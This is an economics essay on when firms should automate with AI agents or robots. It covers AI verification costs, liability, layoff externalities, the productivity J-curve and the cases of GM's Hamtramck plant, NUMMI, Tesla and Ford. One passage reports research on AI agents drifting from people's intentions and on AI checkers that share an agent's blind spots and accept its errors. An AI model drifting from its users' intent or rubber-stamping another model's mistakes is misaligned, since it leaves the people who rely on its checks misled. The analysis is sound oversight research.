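The paper's most alarming predictions depend on this assumption. One is a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output booms while people get little of value from it. Another is a tipping point beyond which each additional agent uses up more than it contributes. If the 360 hours counted as output, agents would have to stray much further from what people intend before the economy reached the tipping point.

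The assumption that unchecked work is worthless to buyers also fits badly with the argument about liability. If it were true, a firm would check its work even with no liability, because otherwise it would have nothing to sell. The paper's full profit formula includes this incentive, since revenue rises with the verifiable share. But Catalini and colleagues leave revenue out when they solve for the verification budget, and the budget falls to its minimum as liability approaches zero only because of that omission.

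So the collapse requires buyers who pay the same whether or not anyone has checked the work. That is believable for a support ticket, where the customer has already bought the product, but less so for commissioned software, where the buyer can refuse to pay if it doesn't work. The argument is stronger when faults take a long time to appear, because a buyer who finds one three years later has already paid.

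Another assumption is that human checking can't grow nearly as fast as computing. This is partly true by definition. Once a machine can do a check, as when a program runs an automated test, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary production instead of verification. Verification therefore depends on people's time because it includes only work that machines can't do. They don't estimate how much of this work remains, which is what matters. They also accept that monitoring tools and simulated training could make checkers more productive. If the cost of checking falls as fast as the cost of automating, which some economists think early adoption could bring about, the gap needn't widen.

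The liability argument holds without this assumption, at least in its extreme form. A shop that bears $20 of each loss would have a financial reason to review only if the price of a review fell from $2 to $0.56. A shop that bears none of the loss would have no financial reason to review even for free, because it would only find errors that cost $6 each to correct.

The remaining assumption is about using AI systems to check other AI systems. Firms will want to do this because it is cheap. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker with the same design as the agent is likely to accept the mistakes the agent is likely to make. In their model, they assume, but don't measure, that replacing human checkers with AI multiplies the rate at which agents drift from people's intentions by a number "much greater than one".

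Such systems plausibly share blind spots, but the consequences depend on what the AI checker replaces. Suppose an AI review of the easy ticket costs $0.10.

| Review of the easy ticket | Errors caught | Cost to the shop | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $1.50 | $5.50 |
| AI, many shared blind spots | 20% | $1.46 | $4.66 |
| Human | 80% | $2.94 | $3.74 |
| AI, few shared blind spots | 80% | $1.04 | $1.84 |

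The poor AI checker is still better than nothing, and the shop would find it barely worth buying. It does harm if it replaces a human reviewer, or if the shop trusts it so much that it gives the agent riskier work. A shop that bears only $20 of each loss has already dropped the human reviewer, so the bigger danger for that shop is trusting the checker too much.

Catalini and colleagues also cite historical failures, which support some parts of their argument better than others. Chemists made thalidomide before anyone could establish its long-term side effects, and patients suffered. That fits a theory about slow verification and harm to others. But when Zillow overpaid for houses in 2021 by relying on its pricing algorithm, it owned the houses and bore the loss itself. It had every reason to check the prices, so this example is closer to an ordinary business mistake.

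### When the cost falls on rival firms

Firms can also impose costs on others without making any errors. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, that worker has less to spend, so every firm in the industry loses some sales.

Suppose seven identical firms each employ 100 people at $100 a day. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate their model with an AI that costs 30% of the wage, so replacing a worker saves $70 a day. The displaced worker recovers 30% of her lost pay through a new job or benefits, which leaves her $70 a day poorer. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so her lost income reduces the industry's sales by $35 a day.

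The firm that replaced her loses only part of the $35. All seven firms make the same amount of the same product, and replacing a worker doesn't change their output. When customers have $35 less to spend, the market price falls until the same output sells for $35 less in total. Each firm sells a seventh of that output, so each loses $5. The firm that replaced the worker gains $70 and loses $5, while its six rivals lose $30 between them. With N firms, each counts only 1/N of the demand lost when it replaces a worker.

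What stops firms from replacing everyone is the cost of fitting AI into their operations. This cost rises steadily with each replacement, from almost nothing for the easiest job to $100 a day for the hundredth. A firm keeps going until the next replacement would cost more to integrate than it gains. If s is the saving per job, d is the demand lost per job, and k is the integration cost of the last and hardest job, each firm automates this share of its jobs:

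**(s − d/N) / k**

If the firms decided together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss and automate a smaller share:

**(s − d) / k**

With s at $70, d at $35 and k at $100, seven competing firms each replace 65 workers, although they would jointly do best if each replaced 35. As the number of firms grows, d/N shrinks towards zero and the number each firm replaces rises towards 70, twice the jointly best number.

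| Each firm's daily result | Jointly best | Seven competing firms | Very many firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers replaced, out of 100 | 35 | 65 | 70 |
| Saving on wages, after paying for AI | $2,450 | $4,550 | $4,900 |
| Lost sales | $1,225 | $2,275 | $2,450 |
| Integration cost | $612.50 | $2,112.50 | $2,450 |
| Change in profit | +$612.50 | +$162.50 | $0 |

With very many firms, competition eliminates the entire gain from automating. Workers are worse off too, because twice as many of them have lost their jobs. Firms can foresee this and still keep automating because, whatever the other six do, replacing the 36th worker earns a firm about $70 and costs it $5 in lost sales and about $36 in integration. Firms would therefore break an agreement to stop at 35 unless something enforced it. A monopolist would stop at 35 without an agreement, since it would bear the whole loss of demand.

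The factor of two comes from illustrative numbers, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that it depends on fairly high integration costs. If the integration cost k were $50, competing firms would replace everyone, while the jointly best number to replace would be 70. If k were $35 or less, replacing all 100 would also be jointly best and the gap would disappear, although displaced workers would be no better off. The gap also disappears if displaced workers quickly find equally good jobs. If their new jobs pay more than the old ones, firms automate too little.

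A more basic objection is that other people's spending may replace what displaced workers no longer spend. The money firms save on wages goes to their owners, who can spend it or save it. If they save more, interest rates should fall, which encourages other people to borrow and spend until total demand recovers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in an economy where this works smoothly, their argument gives no reason to tax automation. But they answer that interest rates sometimes can't fall far enough because they are already close to zero, and that displaced workers often can't borrow against future pay. They also argue that rich owners buy few mass-market goods, and that firms making such goods can't switch quickly to luxuries.

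These are reasons to think the problem could be real in bad conditions, but they don't establish how large it is. The clearest sign would be falling profits in an industry with large layoffs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say layoffs haven't yet reached the scale at which this would show.

Their model is about jobs and demand, not oversight. In it, a task produces the same output whether a person or a machine does it, so there are no errors to catch. The firms' interests also differ from the shop's. All seven firms would earn more if a law limited each of them to 35 replacements, whereas a law requiring the shop to review its easy tickets would cost it $1.44 per ticket.

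## The case that automating early is how firms learn

A firm that loses money on an AI agent this year may be paying for knowledge it will use for years. On this view, most early losses are an investment, and firms that hold back are making a mistake.

### A loss that buys something

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes how steam, electricity and computers each took decades to raise productivity much, even though they spread through the whole economy and kept improving. Factory owners, for example, needed a generation to rearrange their buildings around electric power. To use such a technology well, a firm has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and adapt its software. Its accounts treat nearly all of this work as an ordinary cost.

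Suppose the shop has ten support workers who each answer 10,000 tickets a year at $6 a ticket, so support costs $600,000 a year. It hires two more people for a year, at $60,000 each, to write down the refund rules, clean up the order records and find out which tickets an AI agent gets wrong. From the second year, the agent cuts the cost of support by $60,000 a year, after subtracting its fees and the cost of reviewing its work and of its errors.

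| Year | Recorded cost of support | Compared with before | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $720,000 | −$120,000 | −$120,000 |
| 2 | $540,000 | +$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| 3 | $540,000 | +$60,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $540,000 | +$60,000 | +$60,000 |

The number of tickets answered per dollar falls by 17% in the first year, then rises to 11% above its old level. On a graph, this dip and recovery looks a bit like a J. The first figure understates the shop's productivity, because that year the shop also produced rules and records worth $120,000, which nobody counted as output. The second overstates it, because the shop relies on those rules and records in later years, but nobody counts them as an input.

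Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate this hidden investment from share prices. When a firm's market value exceeds its recorded assets, they treat part of the excess as the value of its procedures and training. They estimate that each dollar of research and development capital is associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value. In the later published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) count the hidden investment that goes with computers and software, and estimate that American productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. They found that AI's own effect was still small then.

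This method assumes that investors value firms correctly. If they overpay for technology firms, it counts the excess as an asset. The model also assumes that the last dollar of hidden investment is worth what it cost. That may be reasonable on average, but the model can't show whether a particular firm spent its money well. A shop that spent $120,000 on consultants and learned nothing would have the same first-year accounts as one that learned a lot.

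A firm can therefore use a J-curve to excuse any loss until somebody sets a date for the gain. In the example, the shop should break even by the end of the third year. It can also look for earlier signs, because the agent's error rate or the cost of a review should start falling before the shop makes a profit.

Learning also depends on oversight. A shop that reviews the agent's hard tickets loses $1.22 on each but finds out what the agent gets wrong. If it skips the review and leaves its customers to bear most of the losses, it makes more money but learns much less, because many of those customers give up without complaining. The J-curve is a decent defence of the losses from reviewing, but it doesn't justify skipping review to save money.

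### Why firms may automate too little

Most firms may have the opposite problem to premature automation. Brookings describes research with MIT on visual tasks, such as inspecting products. Computer vision could technically do 80% of these tasks, but automation would be profitable for only 23%, measured by workers' pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work, because few firms have enough of any one task to cover the cost of a custom system.

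If vendors sold the same systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the 23% could rise to as much as 88%. A firm is still right not to build its own system, but a lot of work stays with people only because each firm would have to pay separately for much the same system.

Firms may also experiment too little, because rivals can copy what an early adopter learns, as Catalini and colleagues argue about methods of checking.

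Li and colleagues add that a firm can choose how accurate a system to buy. The cost of a task is then:

**wages × (1 − share of work saved) + cost of a system that accurate**

They measure the work saved by how much uncertainty the system removes. Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species, and a system narrows the list to five. By this measure it has done about three quarters of her work, although it hasn't identified the animal.

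Li and colleagues estimate that a small system saves 80% of the work on a simple yes-or-no judgement. Raising that to 91% takes four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times the size.

Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for a task and can choose between two systems.

| | System that does 80% of the work | System that does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the system | $20,000 | $60,000 |
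| Wages for the remaining work | $20,000 | $0 |
| Total for one firm | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Total per firm if ten firms share the system | $22,000 | $6,000 |

A single firm should buy the less accurate system and keep people for the rest. If it automated everything first, bringing some people back would move it towards the cheapest arrangement. Similarly, the shop's average cost would fall from $5.38 to $5.02 if it took its hard tickets back from the agent. Klarna, a payments company that returned some customer service to people, may have made this kind of correction.

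But the last row of the table shows why partial automation may not last. In the estimates by Li and colleagues, firms that build their own systems fully automate 2.4% of the pay for visual tasks and partly automate another 8.4%. If the whole economy shares each system, full automation covers 95.8% of that pay. Vendors already sell AI agents to many firms, so shared systems may be closer to the future of office work, although firms still have their own rules, such as those for refunds.

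Their equation also has no separate term for checking. In it, people do whatever the system leaves unfinished, without spending time finding out which part that is. But in a support queue, somebody has to pick out the tickets the agent can't handle. If a firm automates too much, then reverses and ends at the best mix, that doesn't show the detour was worthwhile, because the firm could have started with the easy tickets.

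### One check for ten steps

Early adopters may also find quicker ways to check AI's work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a series of steps. A worker who uses AI for one step asks for the result, checks it and tries again until it is right. If each attempt takes her a minute and has a 50% chance of success, the step takes her two minutes on average.

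She can also let the AI pass its work from one step to the next and check only the final result. Each attempt still takes her a minute, but every step has to succeed. If p is the chance that a step succeeds, the expected time for a chain of n steps is:

**minutes per attempt ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)**

Suppose a job has ten equally difficult steps, each of which takes five minutes by hand, or 50 minutes in total.

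| Chance that each step succeeds | Worker's time, checking every step | Worker's time, one check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.7 minutes | 165 minutes |
| 80% | 12.5 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| 95% | 10.5 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 99% | 10.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

Better AI barely helps a worker who checks every step. If she checks only once, at the end, an improvement from 80% to 95% saves her more than four fifths of her time. At 80%, two chains of five steps would be faster still, taking 6.1 minutes. Small improvements in AI may therefore do little for a firm until they make a longer chain worthwhile, and then the savings arrive all at once. Demirer and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the J-curve. A firm with a disappointing agent may need only a slightly better one to reach that point.

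The order of the steps matters too. In one of their examples, AI always succeeds at half the steps and at the others only 10% of the time. A ten-step job takes 30 minutes if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if the easy steps come first, because the worker can then chain them. They also find that AI does fewer steps in occupations where the steps suited to it are scattered. This evidence is only suggestive, because a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation.

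The savings rest on the generous assumptions that the checker always recognises a correct result and that checking a long chain takes her no longer than checking its last step. In a ten-step chain where each step has a 95% chance of being correct, about 40% of attempts contain a mistake. If she catches 80% of the bad results, 12% of the work she accepts is wrong, only slightly more than the 10% if she checked every step equally well. But a mistake in the second step may be hard to see in the tenth. If she catches only 40% of the bad results, 29% of the work she accepts is wrong.

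This matters even more if the firm hires someone cheaper to do the checking. In another of the paper's examples, a skilled worker does a step in five hours at an hourly wage of 5, which costs 25. A less skilled worker with AI needs eight hours because only one attempt in eight succeeds, but her hourly wage is 1, so the step costs 8. The firm saves money even though the work takes longer. If she can't tell which of the eight attempts is right, the saving may disappear.

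### When a computer can do the checking

Mathematics comes closest to meeting the model's assumption. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines long, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody could have reviewed it by reading it, but the communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

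The length of the proof hardly matters here, because the computer checks every step for very little money. People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less work than reading the proof. They don't need to trust the AI that wrote it.

This works because mathematicians can define exactly what counts as a correct proof. The shop can do something similar for part of its work. A simple program can confirm that an order has two identical charges and that the refund doesn't exceed one of them. It can't determine whether a customer's remark on the phone amounted to cancelling her subscription. Automatic checks will probably make easy tickets even cheaper, while the hard ones still need a person's judgement.

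### What a tenfold gain each year would mean

Even if the cost of checking doesn't change, the agent may improve enough to make an early purchase worthwhile. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

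This could change the answer for the shop within months. Suppose the agent is equally likely to go wrong at any moment while it works on a hard ticket, and its time horizon for such tickets doubles every 3.6 months. Its error rate would fall from 15% to the break-even rate of about 10% in a little over two months. After four and a half months it would be 6.6%, and the shop could stop reviewing.

Forecasts have also been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. A firm that plans for slow progress could also underestimate what AI will be able to do.

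The rate of improvement seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

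The more serious objection is that METR's trend comes largely from work with checkable answers. AI companies can train a model on such work automatically by rewarding it whenever a program confirms the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR also tested some judgement by asking models to design new tests of AI, but its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

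Results from real workplaces are uneven too. *Research acceleration* (2026) is OpenAI's study of how its own researchers use agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with estimates based on METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons at work doubled as fast as METR's, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly, so the delay could be far longer.

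The agent may still improve on hard tickets, but the shop can't predict when from METR's trend, so it should measure its own agent's error rate every few months.

### Wait, replace people or run a trial

Fast progress is a reason both to prepare and to wait. AI companies will account for most of the drop in the agent's error rate, and the shop can benefit from that without losing money on today's model. But starting early gives the shop things a vendor can't supply, such as clean records and a good idea of which tickets to keep for people.

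Economists treat this kind of choice as an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to act later. An option is valuable when the future is uncertain and a decision is expensive to undo. For the shop, losing its staff is the part that would be expensive to undo.

Suppose 30,000 of the shop's 100,000 tickets are hard, which is a year's work for three people. If the agent handles them all, with review, the shop loses $36,600 in the first year. There is an even chance that the agent's error rate then falls to 5%, in which case the shop can drop the review and save $75,000 a year. If the agent doesn't improve and the shop has let the three workers go, it has to spend $20,000 to hire and train each replacement.

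Suppose also that the shop needs a year to learn to use the agent, whenever it starts. If the shop waits, it spends the second year learning and roughly breaks even. It could instead keep its staff, try the agent on a tenth of the hard tickets and review all of the agent's work.

| Result over two years | Agent improves | Agent doesn't improve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the three workers now | +$38,400 | −$96,600 | −$29,100 |
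| Wait a year | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Try the agent on a tenth of the tickets | +$71,340 | −$3,660 | +$33,840 |

The trial is the best option because it costs little and leaves both choices open. Replacing the workers now would be better than waiting only if the agent had at least a 72% chance of improving.

The J-curve and the chain model suggest that the gains come from redesigning a whole process, so a trial on a tenth of the tickets may miss them. This is a fair argument for moving fast, but the effect would have to be very strong to change the result here. Even if the shop needed half of the second year to expand from the trial, replacing everyone at once would be better only if the chance of improvement were above 95%.

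The $20,000 for each replacement may also be too low. Experienced workers know things that nobody has written down, which new workers can't learn from colleagues who have left. Experienced workers are also best able to tell whether the agent has handled a hard ticket correctly, so a shop that lets them go too early may find it harder to judge when the agent is good enough.

Waiting can also cause losses that are hard to reverse. A rival that learns sooner may win customers who don't come back, and the shop's best workers may retire before anyone records what they know. The shop can reduce the second risk by writing down its rules now, which will be useful whichever model it eventually buys. Elaborate fixes for the current model's mistakes are less worthwhile, since the next model may not make the same ones.

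## Did factory automation fail because it came too early?

In the 1980s General Motors, the largest American carmaker, filled new factories with robots that its staff had hardly used, rather than running a small trial first. Roger Smith, who became chairman in 1981, had found that GM spent $2,500 more to build a car than its Japanese rivals did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Offer Hides a Bigger Crisis Than Meets Eye* (1986). The exchange rate explained about a third of that gap, and Smith blamed much of the rest on labour. Armstrong and Shah write in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* that he came back from visiting a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate. According to Assembly Magazine, GM had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by the end of the decade.

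### What broke at Hamtramck

GM's showpiece was a plant on the border between Detroit and the small city of Hamtramck, which opened in 1985 to build Cadillacs and other expensive cars. University of Texas' *GM's Plants* puts its cost at $500 million and lists 260 robots and 50 driverless carriers. GM expected the robots and 4,500 workers to build 60 cars an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985). (Detroit had bought up 1,500 homes, businesses and churches to make room. One city councillor thought this could cost the public $200 million, none of which would appear in GM's accounts.)

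The car industry analyst Maryann Keller visited the plant and saw the line stand still for hours while technicians debugged software. Computers also sent wrong instructions, so body parts ended up on the wrong cars, according to IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*. Robots put Buick bumpers on Cadillacs because they couldn't tell the models apart, according to Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016), and GM had to send some cars to an old Cadillac plant for repainting. In the most famous story, the painting robots painted each other. In a comment on the Lean Blog article, an engineer who worked with the plant at the time suspects this is a legend that grew out of some stray spray.

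People were supposed to monitor the machines, but they couldn't adjust the robots in time because the computers gave them more data than they could read. The University of Texas' *Results* cites press reports for this. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that automation can leave operators with the hardest parts of a job.

A year after it opened, the plant was running at half its capacity. It was doing little better in early 1992, when *Can GM Remodel Itself?* (Taylor, 1992) called it "perpetually uneconomic". By then weak sales were probably part of the reason, since GM's share of the American market had fallen from 46% in 1979 to about 35%.

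Clearer evidence comes from *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in November 1986. GM's two newest automated plants employed more people and were less productive than many of its American rivals' older factories. Smith conceded that the software had been a problem. GM had planned to build its next family cars on robot carriers that moved between separate workstations, but went back to an ordinary assembly line.

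Such a plant could look cheap on paper, according to Robert Lutz, a senior executive at several American carmakers, because GM counted every assembly worker it removed as a saving. But GM replaced those workers with technicians, who earned much more, and with machinery that cost the same whether or not it was running. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* quotes Lutz as saying that GM could hope to make a return only by running such plants at full capacity.

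Suppose 100 assembly workers at $30 an hour build 60 cars an hour. An automated line needs only 40 of them, plus 15 technicians at $60 an hour and machines that cost $600 for each hour the firm plans to run them.

| Cost per car | Old line | Automated, running well | Automated, half the orders | Automated, broken half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly workers | $50 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Technicians | – | $15 | $15 | $30 |
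| Machines | – | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| Total | $50 | $45 | $55 | $90 |

If orders halve, the firm can run either line for half as many hours and pay its staff for less time, but it still has to pay for all the machines. If a line breaks down, the firm also has to pay its staff while they wait. Even when everything works, the automated line saves $30 a car on assembly workers but only $5 a car overall.

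With enough orders, the automated line is cheaper than the old one only if it works at least 90% of the time. Automating before the line can reach that level is premature. A firm might reach it by waiting for more reliable robots or by running its factory better, so either unreliable robots or poor management could explain the failure of a plant like Hamtramck.

### What GM spent, and why it kept spending

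Published figures for GM's automation spending range from $40 billion to $90 billion, mostly because they cover different things. The Tuck School's case study gives $40 to $45 billion. It also quotes GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, who said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion since 1980 on its whole car business, not just automation. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) gives over $45 billion for automation and acquisitions together from 1980 to 1985. Lean Blog gives $90 billion over ten years and describes it all as automation spending.

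The yearly figures in Jensen (1993), *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems*, resolve most of the confusion about how much GM spent. GM's capital spending was $42.9 billion from 1980 to 1985 and $77.4 billion from 1980 to 1989. Taylor also gives $77 billion for plants and equipment in the 1980s, and his $90 billion figure includes acquisitions, such as Hughes Aircraft and the computer services company EDS.

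The best-supported totals for GM's capital spending are therefore about $43 billion by 1985 and $77 billion for the decade. Both are upper limits on what GM spent on factory automation, since they include all its other buildings and equipment. From 1980 to 1984, about two thirds of the spending only matched the depreciation of GM's existing assets.

GM bore most of these losses itself, so it had good reason to stop. By 1985, internal reports showed that four years of heavy spending hadn't reduced the Japanese cost advantage. But the next year GM raised its capital spending to $11.7 billion, the highest of the decade.

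Jensen argues that a company with plenty of cash can keep funding projects that lose money until a crisis forces it to stop. The board didn't force a stop either. The Tuck School's case study describes formal meetings with little open discussion, and quotes a retired director who said that "unanimity on this board is assumed". Better accounting should eventually correct this kind of mistake, but in a rich company that can take ten years.

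### Why cars per employee misleads

In 1986, GM built 11.7 cars per employee, Ford built 16.1 and Toyota built 57.7. These figures, also from the Tuck School, partly reflect how many of its own parts each company made. GM made more than two thirds of the parts in its cars, while Toyota bought far more of its parts from other companies, whose workers aren't counted in its figure.

Suppose a carmaker has 100 employees, 60 of whom make parts, and builds 1,200 cars a year. If it sells its parts division and buys the same parts from the new owner, its cars per employee rise from 12 to 30, even though everyone is doing the same work as before.

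*The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012) describes a much fairer comparison. It counts the hours of everyone in an assembly plant, including managers, but only for work that nearly every such plant does, which excludes tasks such as pressing body panels and making seats. It also adjusts for the size of the car and its optional equipment.

In 1989 and 1990, American companies' plants in North America took 24.9 hours per car by this measure, and Japanese plants in Japan took 16.8. Individual GM plants could be further behind. Helper and Henderson cite an adjusted comparison in which GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed nearly twice as many hours as Toyota's Takaoka plant, so Toyota was well ahead but far from five times as productive.

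### An old plant with few robots

GM owned half of a factory that had closed most of this gap with hardly any new technology. The factory, in Fremont, California, had been one of GM's worst when it shut down in 1982, with more than 20% of its workers absent on a typical day. GM and Toyota reopened it in 1984 as a joint venture called New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, for which GM supplied the building and Toyota ran the plant.

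*Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that 99% of the first production workers had worked at the old plant. Toyota added a shop for pressing body panels but otherwise changed little, and the factory had only a few robots.

Within two years, NUMMI's productivity was almost twice that of the old plant in its best years and 40% above that of a typical GM plant. Absenteeism fell below 3%. Helper and Henderson describe NUMMI's productivity and quality as comparable to those of Toyota's plants in Japan.

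Toyota changed how people worked. New production workers had more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, whereas a typical American car worker rarely got more than 40 in a year. They worked in teams of four to six and learned each other's jobs. NUMMI also promised to cut managers' pay before laying anyone off. When poor sales in 1987 and 1988 left the plant running below 65% of capacity, it kept its workers and sent them to classes.

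Management wasn't the only thing that had changed. NUMMI built a car that Toyota had designed, and Toyota sent about 300 people to help with the launch. The workers also knew what losing their jobs could mean, because those who had found other work after the old plant closed had taken average pay cuts of about 40%. Still, more robots can't explain the improvement. NUMMI shows that GM could have made large gains without the machines it bought for Hamtramck, but it doesn't show that better managers could have made those machines work.

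### Stable first, then automated

According to Lean Blog, Toyota's rule is that a factory should make a process stable before automating it. A process is stable when people do it the same way each time and get nearly the same result.

If door panels arrive a few millimetres out of line, for example, an experienced worker pushes each one into place without thinking much about it. A robot that repeats one exact movement will fit some of them badly. The factory would usually do better to find out why the panels vary than to buy a more adaptable robot. Once they stop varying, a simple robot may be good enough, and some steps may turn out to be unnecessary. Checking also gets easier because a bad panel stands out when all the others look the same.

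At NUMMI, the workers and their team leaders themselves broke each job down into separate movements and wrote out the best sequence. The plant also used tools and packaging that made it hard to fit the wrong part. Hamtramck started with automation instead. Lean Blog recounts that a Toyota adviser, Susumu Uchikawa, warned GM that it was overloading the plant with untested automation and a new workforce.

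Firms can apply this rule too strictly. Some jobs, such as spot welding, are hard for people to do consistently, so a firm that insists on perfect consistency before automating them might never do it. A robot may be the best way to make these jobs consistent.

Toyota's workers could also stop the line, which workers at a traditional GM factory weren't allowed to do. At NUMMI, a worker who noticed a problem pulled a cord to call the team leader, and the line stopped if they couldn't solve it within 60 seconds. This let the people closest to the work oversee it.

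But stopping the line can cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit for a popular model, according to Helper and Henderson. Suppose a worn tool leaves a bolt loose on every car, and tightening it later costs $100 a car. If the line makes 60 cars an hour and nobody acts for four hours, the repairs cost $24,000, so it is well worth stopping for a minute to change the tool. If only one car has a loose bolt, stopping for a minute costs a hundred times as much as the repair.

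Rules can't cover every case like this, so the system depends on trust. Managers have to trust workers not to pull the cord for a rest, which Toyota's managers worried about before they installed the cord at NUMMI. Workers have to trust managers not to punish them for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

Helper and Henderson argue that this trust was the hardest thing for GM to copy. A vice president once ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. GM's factory in Van Nuys, California, adopted some of NUMMI's methods but improved much less, and GM soon closed it.

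### More robots, fewer hours

Hamtramck did get better. The plant reported a 65% rise in productivity between 1986 and 1991, although from a very low starting point. Its manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that production improved when the plant removed technology that was unproven or in the wrong place, but he gave more of the credit to involving the workers. When assemblers looked at the designs for two new Cadillacs, the company made almost 300 changes. The number of fasteners in the Seville's bumpers fell from 217 in the 1990 model to 34 in the 1992 model.

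Ten years later, GM's Detroit-Hamtramck plant had more than 1,100 robots, about four times as many as when it opened. AD&P's *GM Detroit Hamtramck Slow Start but Gaining Speed* reports that the plant needed 43.1 hours to build a car in 1999 and 30.4 in the first nine months of 2001. GM credited a new management system that included cords for stopping the line, ways of preventing common errors and more worker involvement.

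Some of the fall may have another cause. The plant had started building a new Buick in 1999, and a new model usually slows a factory down at first. But the number of robots didn't prevent the plant from improving.

This history also casts doubt on the view that early losses are an investment in learning. According to Taylor, some of the robots that GM bought in the mid-1980s stood unused by 1992, so GM had mostly wasted whatever it spent learning about them. The methods that helped in 2001 resembled those that NUMMI had been using since 1984, in an old building with little automation. Helper and Henderson estimate that GM took more than 20 years to adopt such methods consistently.

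### Tesla in NUMMI's old building

NUMMI closed in 2010 and Tesla took over the building. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, planned to make the Model 3 there with far more automation than other carmakers used. He aimed to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 but postponed the date twice. In the last week of March 2018, Tesla made 2,020 cars.

One cause was a complicated network of conveyor belts that carried parts through the factory. It didn't work reliably, so Tesla tore it out. Another was a robot on the battery line that picked up fibreglass mats and placed them on top of the battery packs. Fluffy material is easy for a person to handle but hard for a robot, and the robot kept failing and holding up production. Musk asked what the mats were for, and someone told him they reduced noise. Tesla then compared the sound inside a car with and without them. Nobody could hear a difference,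 so Tesla got rid of the mats and the robot.

Tesla also gave some automated steps back to people and set up an extra assembly line that relied much more on manual work, in a large tent outside. In the last week of June it made 5,031 Model 3s, about a fifth of them in the tent. That was a short-term push, and Tesla averaged about 4,100 a week over the next three months.

Output recovered too quickly for better robots to have been the reason. Timing could still have caused the trouble, because removing a machine that isn't ready would help just as much as removing one that managers had misused. But timing doesn't explain the mistake with the mats. A robot from 2026 might handle them perfectly, but it would still be doing a job that didn't need doing. It's less clear whether the conveyor was a bad idea or a reasonable one that needed another year of testing.

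### Ford's cameras and engineers

Ford installed about 900 AI cameras as part of its quality checks, and over three years it hired, rehired or promoted about 350 veteran engineers, or fewer than 120 a year. A popular story exaggerates this, claiming that Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI, saw its quality suffer and had to rehire 350 of them. But the 350 include people who had never worked at Ford before and people who had never left, and the total doesn't show how many had come back.

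Ford's standing with J.D. Power, a research firm that surveys car owners about faults, improved in 2026. The company credited its experienced engineers but said AI had also contributed. Ford seems to have added human expertise to its automated checks instead of choosing between them, so this is a poor example of a reversal of automation.

The overall result can't show which of the two helped more. When MacDuffie and Pil used J.D. Power's data to compare factories, they counted only problems that an assembly plant controls, such as paint flaws, rattles and water leaks, and left out those with engines, transmissions and steering.

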